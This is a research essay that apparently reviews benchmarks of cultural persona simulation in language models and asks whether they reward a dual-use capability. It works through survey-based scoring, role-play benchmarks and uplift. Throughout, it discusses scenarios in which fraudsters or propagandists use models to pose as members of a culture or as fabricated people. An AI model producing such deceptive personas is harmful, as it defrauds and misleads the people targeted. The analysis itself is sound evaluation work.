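# Cultural persona simulation as a dual-use capability in language model evaluation

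## What is cultural persona simulation, and why might it be dual-use?

In cultural persona simulation, a language model answers, talks or acts as a member of a particular national or professional culture would. Interest in it grew partly out of a complaint about fairness. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* that many models follow a single, often Western, set of values, which suits some users far better than others. Researchers have responded with benchmarks, standardised tests that score models on a fixed set of tasks. Some give a model more points the more closely it imitates a given group. Someone could use the same skill to pass as a member of that group among strangers.

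A user can paste an email about an overdue invoice into a chatbot and ask it to "reply as a Kenyan accountant would". A company that plans to sell bookkeeping software in Nairobi might do this to see where a local user would get stuck. A firm might use the replies to train new staff before they deal with Kenyan clients. A fraudster might send the reply to that firm's payments team and sign it as a colleague from the Nairobi office. The model could produce the same text in all three cases, but only the payments team wouldn't know that a machine wrote it.

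Persona simulation already has legitimate uses. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that imitate people, lists simulating users to test a product among current uses. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025) describes GPTeach, which lets novice teachers practise on simulated students with different personas and needs, and Rehearsal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate conflicts so that people could practise resolving them. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of cultural blind spots in safety checks on image generators, has a model judge images in the persona of someone from one of six regions, because recruiting human judges from every region is expensive. The paper calls the simulated judges an imperfect proxy for real ones.

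### Four abilities under one name

Much of the research groups these abilities under "cultural competence", a term that is too broad. *TALES* (2025), a study of how models portray cultures in stories, uses it as a synonym for cultural alignment and cultural awareness. It also borrows a pyramid model of competence, with knowledge near the bottom and the ability to interact with or represent diverse cultures at the top. But interacting with Kenyans is different from representing a Kenyan, which involves speaking as somebody else. We can instead separate four abilities and arrange them as a ladder: knowing, adapting, answering and passing.

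Knowing a culture means having facts about it, such as its holidays, laws and manners. *CultureSynth* (2025) tests this knowledge with questions and answers. It merges library classifications from five countries and regions into 12 main topics and 130 subtopics, then generates questions across them.

Adapting means giving good help to a user who comes from the culture. *CCBENCH* (2026) poses health questions that only imply the user's norms, and checks whether the advice fits them. A model that recommends a midday snack to someone who has hinted at a religious fast would do badly. In the July 2026 study, no model was strongly proficient, and most did poorly even when the prompt stated the user's norms. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a catalogue of model skills, similarly defines cultural competence as knowledge of a group's norms, reflection on one's own assumptions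 and a willingness to change one's practice to suit the client. A Norwegian doctor can do all of this for a Somali patient without pretending to be Somali.

A model simulating a cultural persona answers questions as members of that culture would. Tan and colleagues prompted models with "You are a typical Singaporean who is", followed by labels such as "Chinese, Buddhist", and asked them questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll of beliefs. They then compared each reply with the most common answer among real Singaporeans of that description, using a sample of 2,012 people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, matched that answer 57.4% of the time. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) treats the models themselves as community members, scoring ten of them in the same table as the human respondents.

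A model passes when members of a group mistake it for one of their own. The best-known results are about passing as human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which participants, after a five-minute conversation, mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for human writing 77% of the time. The result doesn't show whether a Kenyan would have taken the model for a Kenyan, or an accountant for an accountant.

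The ladder is ordered by closeness to deception, which need not match the order of difficulty. A model that knows very little about Kenya might pass as Kenyan in a two-line email, while one that knows a great deal might still sound like a guidebook. A model can also predict a group's survey answers badly and still pass as a member of that group. In the survey, Singaporeans rated on a ten-point scale whether governments should tax the rich to subsidise the poor. The most common answer was 5 among those aged 25 to 34 and 10 among those over 65. A model that answers 7 for both groups loses marks on both, but no Singaporean would decide a stranger was an impostor for saying 7, because many Singaporeans don't give their group's most common answer.

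Papers use "competence" to mean different things. *CultureSynth* uses it for correct answers to questions about culture, *CCBENCH* for health advice that fits the user, and *Carefully Considering Culture* for agreement with human survey respondents. So someone who reads that a new model has gained in cultural competence can't tell from that phrase alone whether it has become more useful to Kenyans or better at sounding like them.

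### Persona prompts and fidelity

The usual way to get a model to answer as a member of a cultural group is a persona prompt, which tells it whom to speak as. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 earlier papers and found three common formats. Some prompts assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some ask the model to think of such a woman and respond about her, and some open with a mock interview in which the persona has already stated her race and gender. The papers also identified the group in different ways, using a plain description, survey-style categories, or only a name such as "Ms. Hernandez".

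These choices change fidelity, which is how closely a simulation matches the answers or behaviour of the real group. Lutz and colleagues asked five openly available models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families 100 questions from American opinion polls, then compared the spread of the models' answers with that of real Americans in each group. Interview formats and names brought the answers closer to the human ones and produced fewer stereotypes. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model simulated people better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. Fidelity therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. A benchmark that uses one fixed wording may underestimate the fidelity a user could get from the same model by trying other prompts, whatever the user's purpose.

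Some frauds also don't require a persona accurate enough to pass among members of the group it imitates. Olteanu and colleagues cite work which found that models asked to portray a demographic group tend to give an outsider's picture of it and to flatten the differences among its members. A Kenyan might notice these flaws at once in a simulated compatriot, but a payments clerk in Frankfurt who has never met a Kenyan accountant might find the persona convincing because the clerk shares the outsider's picture.

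### Invented people and real ones

A fraudster who signs as a colleague might use the name of the actual head of accounts in Nairobi. This is impersonation, which means posing as a particular real person or institution. The fraudster could also sign as a new hire who doesn't exist. This is a fabricated identity, an invented person whom someone presents to others as real. A chatbot that plays a *Game of Thrones* character for a fan deceives nobody, because no one is presenting the character as real.

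Olteanu and colleagues argue that simulating a specific, recognisable person, such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, raises more concern about deception, impersonation and missing consent than simulating a generic AI researcher. They add that fictitious characters raise less concern about impersonation when nobody could match them to a real person or group. They are clearly right about harm to the person copied, since an invented new hire has no reputation to lose. But a payments clerk tricked by the simulated new hire loses the same money whether that person is real or invented.

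The two frauds also require different skills. To impersonate the head of accounts, a fraudster needs her turns of phrase, perhaps her voice, and some idea of what she said in last week's meeting. Imitating a typical Kenyan accountant supplies none of these. The invented new hire only has to be believable as a member of the group, and persona prompts are better suited to that. *CuRSE-Bench*, citing earlier work, notes that they shift a model's behaviour along group lines more than individual ones. Cultural benchmarks are therefore probably more relevant to fabricated identities than to impersonation.

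### Dual-use and uplift

A technology is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language technology more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of tools and research developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes unintended harm, so any damage done by a persona that unintentionally caricatures Hispanic women would be a bias problem rather than dual use. In 2022, Kaffee and colleagues also asked researchers in the field to rate how open their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Text generation and dialogue systems both averaged 3.8, while resources and evaluation, the area that includes benchmarks, averaged 3.1. The survey had only 48 complete responses, so this is at most weak evidence that the areas differ.

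A simulation of a group can be misused even if nobody uses it to pose as a member. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes a hypothetical model of how immigrants in a country behave. A government could use it to design better housing and health services, or to find the deportation strategy that immigrants would be least able to evade. The second use needs only the answering rung, because the official who runs the simulation doesn't need immigrants to mistake it for a neighbour. Fraud and covert propaganda, by contrast, depend on someone believing that the persona is a real person.

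To call a capability dual-use says nothing about how much it helps a wrongdoer. Uplift is the word for that: how much better an actor does at a defined task with the model than with the other means available. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without the model still have search engines and other ordinary tools. Take some invented numbers. A fraudster who has never been to Kenya writes to 100 payments teams with the help of a search engine and a translation program, and four of them believe the Nairobi story. With a language model, eight believe it, so U is 2. A second fraudster, who trained as an accountant in Nairobi, convinces eight teams either way, so U is 1. The model and its benchmark score are identical in both cases. If the first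 fraudster had convinced nobody without the model, the ratio would be infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a flag that the model has given someone an ability they lacked altogether.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects competing definitions of "uplift" and finds that OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant improvement from one model version to the next. By that definition, any rise in a cultural benchmark score would count as uplift. In the sense that matters for misuse, uplift means what a person manages to do with a model's help. A benchmark score doesn't measure this because it only describes the model's outputs on a fixed test.

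### Two claims

Whether cultural benchmarks reward a dangerous capability depends on two claims. The measurement claim is that the benchmarks measure a skill that misusers need. The bottleneck claim is that a lack of this skill limits the harm misusers can do. If both are true, training a model towards a higher score also makes it more useful to fraudsters and propagandists. If only the measurement claim is true, scores can rise without much change in the harm done. If misusers lack some cultural skill that the benchmarks don't measure, the danger is real but won't show up in the scores.

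There is a fair case that tests of cultural persona simulation also measure a capability that could be misused. An influence operation tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. If it is run from abroad, it may have to sound local. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) expected models to help propagandists who lack linguistic or cultural knowledge of their target. A test of whether a model answers as Singaporeans do looks close to a test of that help, though how close is less clear. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) objects that most cultural benchmarks are static, while people largely enact culture through interaction. A con also takes place through interaction, so a static benchmark may not measure how well a model could help with one.

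The bottleneck claim could be wrong even if the benchmarks measured the right skill perfectly. The 2023 influence-operations report names four things a propagandist needs: the existence of a suitable model, access to it, a way to spread its output, and an effect on the audience. Cultural fluency helps mainly with the last, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distributing content often costs more than producing it. Propagandists can also get fluency without a model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) observes that they can hire freelancers in the target country, who already have the cultural context. Existing defences matter too, because email filters can catch targeted scam messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and asks for evidence of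 marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what society already faces. Finally, once a persona is good enough to fool the clerk in Frankfurt, a better one may not help the fraudster.

Still, the freelancers can more easily compromise the operation's security. Using a model avoids confiding in an outsider, and it may also make personalised messages cheaper to produce. So the bottleneck claim might hold for some actors but not others. A state agency that employs native speakers probably gains little from a model that imitates a Kenyan accountant more convincingly, while a small fraud ring with no contacts in Nairobi could gain a good deal, provided it already has a way to reach the payments team and get the money out.

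## What do benchmarks based on national surveys reward?

Researchers often turn opinion polls into cultural benchmarks. They ask a model the poll's questions, tell it to answer as a national of a particular country, and score how closely its answers match those of people who live there. This tests the model's ability to answer questions in persona, which is one of several abilities involved in cultural simulation. It's less clear whether a high score also measures an ability an impostor could use.

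### From opinion poll to test

The World Values Survey, which Tan and colleagues used for their Singaporean personas, is a popular source because it covers dozens of countries. Another is the questionnaire of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Many of its questions are about what people want from a job.

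The researcher first picks multiple-choice questions that make sense without local context, since a model has no neighbourhood or health to report on, and then names the country in the prompt. Because people in any country disagree, one answer isn't enough. The researcher either asks each question many times and counts the replies, or reads off the probability the model gives each option. Both methods produce a split, such as 90% for one option and 10% for the other. The researcher then compares that split with the real one from the survey and averages the result over all the questions.

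Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced an early example, GlobalOpinionQA, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They wrote it to test whose opinions a model represents, and took its 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's global polls. They tested one model, from Anthropic. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't change this much, but asking how someone from a given country would respond brought the answers closest to that country's.

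Durmus and colleagues warned that their measure has limited construct validity, meaning it may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Pollsters wrote the survey questions for people, not to test language models.

### Scoring the match

GlobalOpinionQA scores each question with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two splits are. Suppose that 60% of people in a country say democracy matters more than a strong economy and 40% say the reverse, while the model splits 90/10. We first average the two splits, which gives 75/25. We then measure how far each split lies from that average and take the mean of the two results:

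JSD = ½ [0.6 log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.25)] + ½ [0.9 log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.25)] ≈ 0.09 bits.

This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its square root, about 0.30, is the distance. The similarity score is one minus the distance, so about 0.70. Identical splits score 1, and splits with no answer in common score 0. (With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the same model would score about 0.75, so it's only safe to compare papers that use the same base.)

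Here is how four imaginary models would do on this question:

| Model's split | Divergence (bits) | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50/50 | 0.007 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 90/10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 100/0 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

A model that answers by coin toss scores 0.91, well above the 90/10 model, which favors the majority answer more strongly than survey respondents do. The model that always gives the majority answer scores lowest, even though anyone who asked it the question once would hear the most common opinion in the country. The score doesn't measure whether any single reply sounds native.

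The benchmark also counts only the option a model chooses, not how it words its answer. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer a Pew question on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model chose "morally unacceptable" and explained that "Russians generally tend to hold more conservative views on sexuality". A Russian giving her own opinion would hardly put it like that.

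A question-by-question score also doesn't show whether one person's answers fit together. A model could match the national split on both churchgoing and the importance of God, yet simulate many weekly churchgoers who say God doesn't matter to them. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) therefore also examines how individual respondents' answers to different questions correlate.

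### Predicting a group and posing as a member

The Russian prompt asked the model for a prediction about Russians without telling it to act as one. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether this distinction affects the answers. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages. One prompt told the model to answer as if it came from a given country, and another asked how it thought someone from there would answer.

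Three of the four models matched national survey answers more closely when asked to predict them than when asked to adopt a persona from the country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the real national distributions was 0.34 with no country named. The persona prompt cut it to 0.31 and the prediction prompt to 0.27. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B showed the same pattern, while the two prompts tied for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the result casts doubt on reading a survey score as a sign of skill at impersonation.

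Benchmarks based on national surveys reward predicting how a population answers questions more than playing a convincing individual. A propagandist could use this skill to find out which opinions are common in a country before writing a post, but it would add something only on questions that no pollster has asked. The World Values Survey, for example, publishes its results, so the propagandist could look up the answer to any question it has already asked.

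The models also did best where the differences between countries are best known. All four improved most clearly on religiosity, and Kenya was among the easier countries because its answers differ clearly from the models' defaults. Trust in institutions was much harder. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Naming the country barely helped for Britain, Canada and the United States. Telling a Canadian from an American takes finer knowledge than telling a Jordanian from a Briton, and the models seem to have had much less of that finer knowledge.

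### Telling a model that it is Japanese

A study from December 2025 shows how erratic country prompts can be. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's 24 questions to eight models. For each model and country they simulated 50 respondents with prompts such as "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question". They then averaged the answers, which ran from 1 to 5, and combined four averages into each dimension. Individualism, for example, is

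35 × (m₄ − m₁) + 35 × (m₉ − m₆) + a constant,

where m₄ is the mean answer to question 4, and so on. If the mean answer to one of these questions shifts by a single step, the dimension moves by 35 points. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the gaps on all six dimensions. An average gap below 15 points per dimension, or 90 in total, counts as a strong match.

With no country named in the prompt, DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model from 2025, was 252 points away from Japan. With the Japan prompt, the distance fell to 98. For OpenAI's GPT-5, also from 2025, it fell from 255 to 253.

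The prompt had a large effect on GPT-5, but the gains and losses in accuracy happened to cancel out. The model's individualism score fell from 78 to −4, which left it even further from Hofstede's published score of 46 for Japan. Its score for uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguity, rose from 30 to 81, close to Japan's 92. Luther and Brown also conclude that GPT-5 moved too far.

Some other results are odder. GPT-4.1 came much closer to Japan when told it was Indian (92 points away) than when told it was Japanese (221). All eight models, when told to be French, were closer to the United States than to France. GPT-4, the oldest OpenAI model tested, came within 74 points of Japan.

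These numbers have several limitations. On 10 of the 24 questions, the average answer hardly varied across models and countries, and one or two questions produced most of the difference on each dimension. The constants, which centre each dimension on 50, also affect every distance. Luther and Brown report that DeepSeek V3.1 improved by 31% across all six countries, but they divide by the total after prompting. Dividing by the starting total gives an improvement of 24%.

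Even so, the distances are a useful warning that these benchmarks probably don't measure how well a model can pose as a Japanese colleague. If they did, GPT-4 would be far better at it than GPT-5, and GPT-5 would do about as well with no persona at all, which seems unlikely. An email from a supposed colleague in Osaka seldom reveals how its writer would score on individualism.

### Personas built from values

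A country's name provides little information about a person, so Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, replaced it with a description of the person's beliefs. They took real World Values Survey respondents' answers to a core set of questions about topics such as religion, authority and family. They turned each answer into a short written description and combined each respondent's descriptions into a persona. To simulate Ghana, they drew respondents from the Ghanaian data, had the model answer as each of them, and averaged the results. They tested the model on questions they had kept out of the personas.

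A May 2026 study tested value personas on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and on ten countries. In most cases the personas predicted a country's average answers better than the country's name or labels such as age, sex and education did. The largest improvements were for countries that appear rarely in the models' training text, such as Ghana. Much of the gain required relatively few personas per country.

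The simulated Ghanaians still agreed with one another far more than real ones do, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. If pₖ is the probability that the model gives to option k, and rₖ is that option's place on the answer scale, the corrected probability is

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ).

Raising T above 1 spreads the answers out but also moves their average towards the middle of the scale, so β shifts the average back. Suppose a model gives the options on a five-point question probabilities of 1%, 4%, 10%, 80% and 5%, for a mean of 3.84. Setting T to 2 cuts the fourth option's share to 52% and lowers the mean to 3.54. Applying β returns the mean to 3.84 and brings the fourth option's share to 57%. After this correction, the simulated answers were spread much more like human ones, and the predicted averages stayed the same.

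Very little of this would help an impostor. The correction adjusts the numbers after the model has answered, so it doesn't make any single reply more Ghanaian. Abels and colleagues note that better predictions for a population don't imply accurate predictions for individuals. The value personas might help a little, because a written list of beliefs could keep an invented person's opinions consistent across messages, but a moderately careful impostor could write such a list by hand.

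Simulated people can match survey results fairly well without being a varied group. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, listed all 93,312 combinations of ten value variables and had gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, write a person to fit each one, including age, job and country. The combinations covered the whole range of values evenly, but most of the people were in their thirties or forties, more than a fifth worked in education or academia, and the United States was the most common country. When the model answered survey questions as these people, the differences between demographic groups still broadly followed those between real groups.

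### The flattening critique

Some critics argue that persona prompts shouldn't stand in for people at all, because they reduce groups to stereotypes. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, with 3,200 participants and 16 American identities, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and outsiders answered while imitating the group. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' text resembled more. They ran four models, including GPT-4, in the summer of 2023.

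For several groups, the models sounded more like the outsiders than like members of the group. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group in America, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model began "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border. The effect wasn't universal, and it disappeared on narrower tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

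Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training. People outside a group often write the text that names it, since members seldom state their identity before giving an opinion. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely words, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. This would explain why all four models gave less varied answers than people did. In 100 replies to a question, the GPT models tended to take only three of the five possible positions.

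Researchers have been slow to check for such problems. *Whose Personae?*, a 2025 review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues of 63 papers that used personas, found that only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative. It also found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and 60% relied on artificial settings unlikely to reflect how people really use a model.

A method can score well on survey benchmarks and still flatten the differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) used four open models with at most 27 billion parameters to measure how much simulated countries differ from one another, as a percentage of how much the real ones do. Prompts that gave only a country exaggerated the differences to between 184% and 501% of the human level. A method that wrote detailed personas shrank them to between 14% and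 59%, but it scored best in most comparisons on standard measures of fit. Some of the shrinkage may be specific to this method, because it chose personality and background traits without regard to country.

Chae and colleagues also ran a check that involved no model. They replaced the real survey answers from each of six countries with the average of all six, so that Kenyans and Germans became identical. This produced only 9% as much error as a typical simulation. Faked data with no national differences would therefore easily beat the typical model, which is a serious problem for a test of cultural simulation.

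Training a model to do well on the survey can reduce the differences between its cultural personas. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models further on answers from the World Values Survey. All six then matched real respondents more closely, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But their answers for different countries became nearly the same, because the models had learned to give whatever answer most people give. On a measure of how much answers differ between cultures, real people score 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the extra training and below 11 after it. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell to 0.5, so a Nigerian persona and a Serbian one would have given practically identical answers.

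This considerably weakens the measurement claim, at least for these benchmarks. A developer who tried to raise a model's survey score this way could make it worse at telling cultures apart.

Researchers who use simulated respondents can reasonably reply to critics that many of them want cheap pilot studies, larger samples, or some coverage of people whom pollsters rarely reach. Wang and colleagues accept that models can supplement human participants, for example in pilot studies or when the material would distress people. Simulated respondents who vary less than real people are probably good enough for a firm that wants to catch a confusing question before paying a thousand people to answer it.

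The defenders can also point to partial repairs. Replacing labels with names helped in the tests by Lutz and colleagues, and it often brought the models' answers closer to what Black Americans said about themselves. Value personas and the correction for spread help with national averages. But when Wang and colleagues raised the randomness of GPT-4's output until its vocabulary was as varied as people's, the text turned into nonsense. Abels and colleagues found that, before correction, answers from GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries still varied much less than those of real respondents, so at least the flattening has continued since the models of 2023. The flattening matters most when simulated answers replace real ones in a decision about the group, and the defenders' reply doesn't work in that case.

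### Is a stereotype good enough for a deceiver?

A stereotype that makes survey results inaccurate might not make a fraud less convincing if the target believes it too, like the Frankfurt payments clerk who shares the outsider's picture of a Kenyan accountant. The results of Wang and colleagues offer some support for this, but it is indirect because nobody in their experiment had to decide whether a message was genuine.

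Readers who belong to the group are harder to fool, but even they can tell little from a single opinion, as with the Singaporeans and the tax question. In the Russian example, the model assigned a 74% probability to "morally unacceptable". That is a bad error in a survey, but about 31% of real Russians chose the same answer, so a single persona who gave it would probably not seem out of place.

A long run of typical opinions would be more suspicious. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, real people gave the most common answer about half the time. If their answers were independent, only about one person in a thousand would give the most common answer to ten questions in a row. Real answers are correlated, so the true figure is probably higher. A persona that is typical in every respect is therefore unusual, but a colleague probably wouldn't notice, because people rarely ask each other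 ten survey questions.

The way a persona writes seems more likely than its opinions to reveal that it is simulated. A blind reader might well notice if a supposedly blind writer kept mentioning what he couldn't see, while a sighted reader might find the same remarks convincing. Measuring how often members of a group notice such things requires tests with live judges, which survey benchmarks don't include.

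Too little variation between simulated personas would probably hinder a propagandist more than a fraudster. A fraudster needs only one persona, but a propagandist who runs two hundred invented Ghanaians needs them to disagree with one another, and models do that badly without help.

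## What do conversational and professional role-play benchmarks reward?

Newer benchmarks go beyond survey questions and put models into conversations, offices and online shops, which are much more like the settings where a con would happen. But most of them still reward serving people of a culture well, which a model can do while openly being a chatbot.

### Personality in local scenes

*Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) introduced CulturalPersonas, the conversational benchmark closest to the surveys. It has 500 questions for each of six countries, and each question tests one of the "Big Five" personality traits. In one, a Brazilian called Lucas is driving through side streets to reach a meeting on time when he comes across a street festival. The model answers as Lucas, choosing from five options that range from exploring the festival (high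 openness to experience) to sticking to the route (low openness).

Before each question, a persona prompt tells the model to imagine being someone "born and raised in" Brazil and describes two Brazilian customs. No answer is right or wrong. A program converts the answers into trait scores and compares their spread with that of scores from real Brazilians who took a standard personality questionnaire. When the model answers in its own words, software estimates which of the five answer options the reply most resembles. People who rated 540 of these replies agreed fairly well with the software (correlations of 0.61 to 0.73).

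Dey and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, all from 2024. The models' trait scores were 12% to 34% closer to human scores on the multiple-choice questions than on other personality tests. This compares one test with another, so it doesn't show that any model became better at simulating Brazilians. The human scores also came from a different questionnaire, and nobody asked a sample of Brazilians what they would do in Lucas's place, so part of the closer match may come from how the answer options are worded. The Saudi sample had only 98 people.

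CulturalPersonas tests how models answer questions, as the surveys do, and scores whole distributions of answers. Dey and colleagues are stricter about single replies. They praise GPT-4o mini for a Brazilian persona that would "happily join" a festival an hour before a meeting, and treat Llama 3's more hesitant reply as a poorer fit for Brazil. But many Brazilians would skip the festival in that situation, so a benchmark that scored individual replies this way would reward caricature.

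### Respecting other people's customs

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) also gives the model a nationality but scores something different. Its 3,060 scenes involve people from 60 countries. In one, Sasha from Morocco and Jim from Thailand are planning a project with Mary, who is Dutch. One model plays Jim and proposes working overtime on 27 April, King's Day, a Dutch public holiday. The model being tested plays Sasha and has to agree on a schedule.

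GPT-4o judges whether Sasha notices the clash, whether she knows the relevant facts about Dutch holidays and values, and how she handles the situation. For her handling of the situation, she gets three points for agreeing on a schedule that respects Mary's holiday, two for respecting the holiday without agreeing on a schedule, and one for agreeing on a schedule that ignores it. GPT-4o matched human markers more than 88% of the time on a sample of 450 scenes.

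GPT-4.1, the best of the 14 models, earned all three points in 58% of scenes. In nearly all the other scenes, it reached its own goal but ignored the custom. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on knowledge of the customs, but identified the clash in only 45% of scenes, compared with 69% for GPT-4.1. So knowing about a culture and adapting to it are separate abilities in practice, as they are on the ladder.

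Although it uses role-play, *SocialCC* tests how well a model adapts. The score depends very little on whether Sasha seems Moroccan, and the judge would apply the same criteria if she were Peruvian. A model could therefore do well without being able to play anyone convincingly.

*CCBENCH* tests the model as an ordinary assistant and gives the persona to the user, a simulated patient from one of six cultures. The model first sees 18 earlier chats that hint at the patient's habits, then answers a health question taken from a real online forum. GPT-5.2 marks each reply against a checklist written for that patient, so a model that assumes every Afghan fasts during Ramadan will lose points.

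GPT-5.2 was also tested. The table shows how often its advice fitted customs the patient follows, and how often it fitted the patient's wish to avoid a custom.

| Information given with the question | Customs the patient follows | Customs the patient avoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier chats | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| A list of the patient's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

With no information about the patient, the model did fairly well for people who avoid their culture's customs, because its usual advice ignores those customs, but badly for people who follow them. The exact percentages are uncertain, since the automatic marker agreed with each of two human annotators on under two-thirds of a sample of replies. But that disagreement can't easily explain such a large gap between the columns.

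The assistant never has to claim to be Afghan. It could begin every reply by saying that it's an AI and still get full marks. *CCBENCH* is therefore the clearest case of a cultural benchmark that rewards good service without requiring the model to pretend to belong to the culture. Training a model to do better on it would give a fraudster little beyond some general knowledge of customs.

The same is mostly true of *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026), a benchmark built around practical help in ten East and Southeast Asian regions. In one dialogue, a Malaysian Chinese father is negotiating with a hotel over a tea ceremony for his child's wedding. He asks what to get in writing, and mentions only in his third message that he'll bring incense. A good assistant should tell him to get the permitted ritual items written into the agreement, and should notice that burning incense may break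 the hotel's fire rules. The assistant sees only the father's messages, while the judge also sees a list of criteria.

GPT-5 mini plays the father and also rates the assistant's helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5. Across 18 models, average ratings ran from 3.25 to 4.28. GPT-5 mini gave itself the highest average, which looks suspicious, but it also agreed with human raters better than the 10 other candidate judges did. Its scores were within one point of the human consensus 90% of the time. *CulSTAR* (2026) extends the dialogues to test whether an assistant stays culturally consistent over a longer conversation.

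*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on editing spreadsheets, writing messages and arranging calendars for invented users in eight cultures and seven languages. The best of nine models completed 49.2% of the 1,600 tasks without altering files it should have left alone. The users have local names, currencies and documents, but the benchmark does not reward the agent for seeming local.

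### The persona on the other side of the conversation

Two of these benchmarks rely on a model that convincingly plays a member of a culture, but that model is the simulated user, which the leaderboard doesn't rank.

*CCBENCH* used GPT-5.2 to write its patients, with instructions to reveal culture through habits and ways of speaking and never state it outright. It then filtered out conversations in which a patient named their background. The judge in *CultureConverse* rates the assistant's help, but also how natural each dialogue sounds and how typical the situation is of the group. These criteria come closer to measuring whether a persona could pass as a member of the group than anything in the assistants' main scores.

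The naturalness ratings range only from 3.83 to 4.07 across the 18 assistants, probably in large part because GPT-5 mini plays the user every time. A researcher could instead keep the assistant fixed and rank models by how well they play the user. This would be useful because more realistic simulated users would make tests of assistants more reliable, but the resulting leaderboard would have much more dual-use potential than the existing one.

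### Doing a job and sounding like someone who does it

Professional benchmarks mostly test whether a model can do the work. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 scenarios, including emergency triage, expense auditing and hotel room pricing. In the hotel scenario, the agent uses software that holds the room inventory and pricing rules. A language model simulates this software, so the benchmark doesn't require access to a real hotel's systems. The agent makes about 16 software calls per task on average, and an automatic checker then compares its actions with a list of requirements. GPT-5.2 came first among 15 models, completing 79.6% of 382 tasks.

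An agent could complete such a task without writing to a colleague. A fraudster posing as a Kenyan accountant doesn't need to produce an audit, because the payments team will never ask to see one, but the email has to read as if it came from someone who chases invoices for a living.

Doing the job and sounding like a professional overlap in professions that produce documents. Hu and colleagues describe GDPVal, a benchmark in which industry experts grade work such as legal briefs and presentations. A brief that doesn't read like a lawyer's work is probably a bad brief. But a good brief is very different from the casual shop talk that might make a stranger seem like a colleague.

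That kind of talk has barely been tested. None of the benchmarks discussed here uses working accountants or nurses to judge whether a message sounds as though one of their own wrote it. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a very wide range of personal traits, but only six of its 2,460 tasks are labelled "Professional", compared with 1,404 on interests such as food and sport. High scores on job benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a model could pose as a member of a profession.

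### Sticking to an assigned profile

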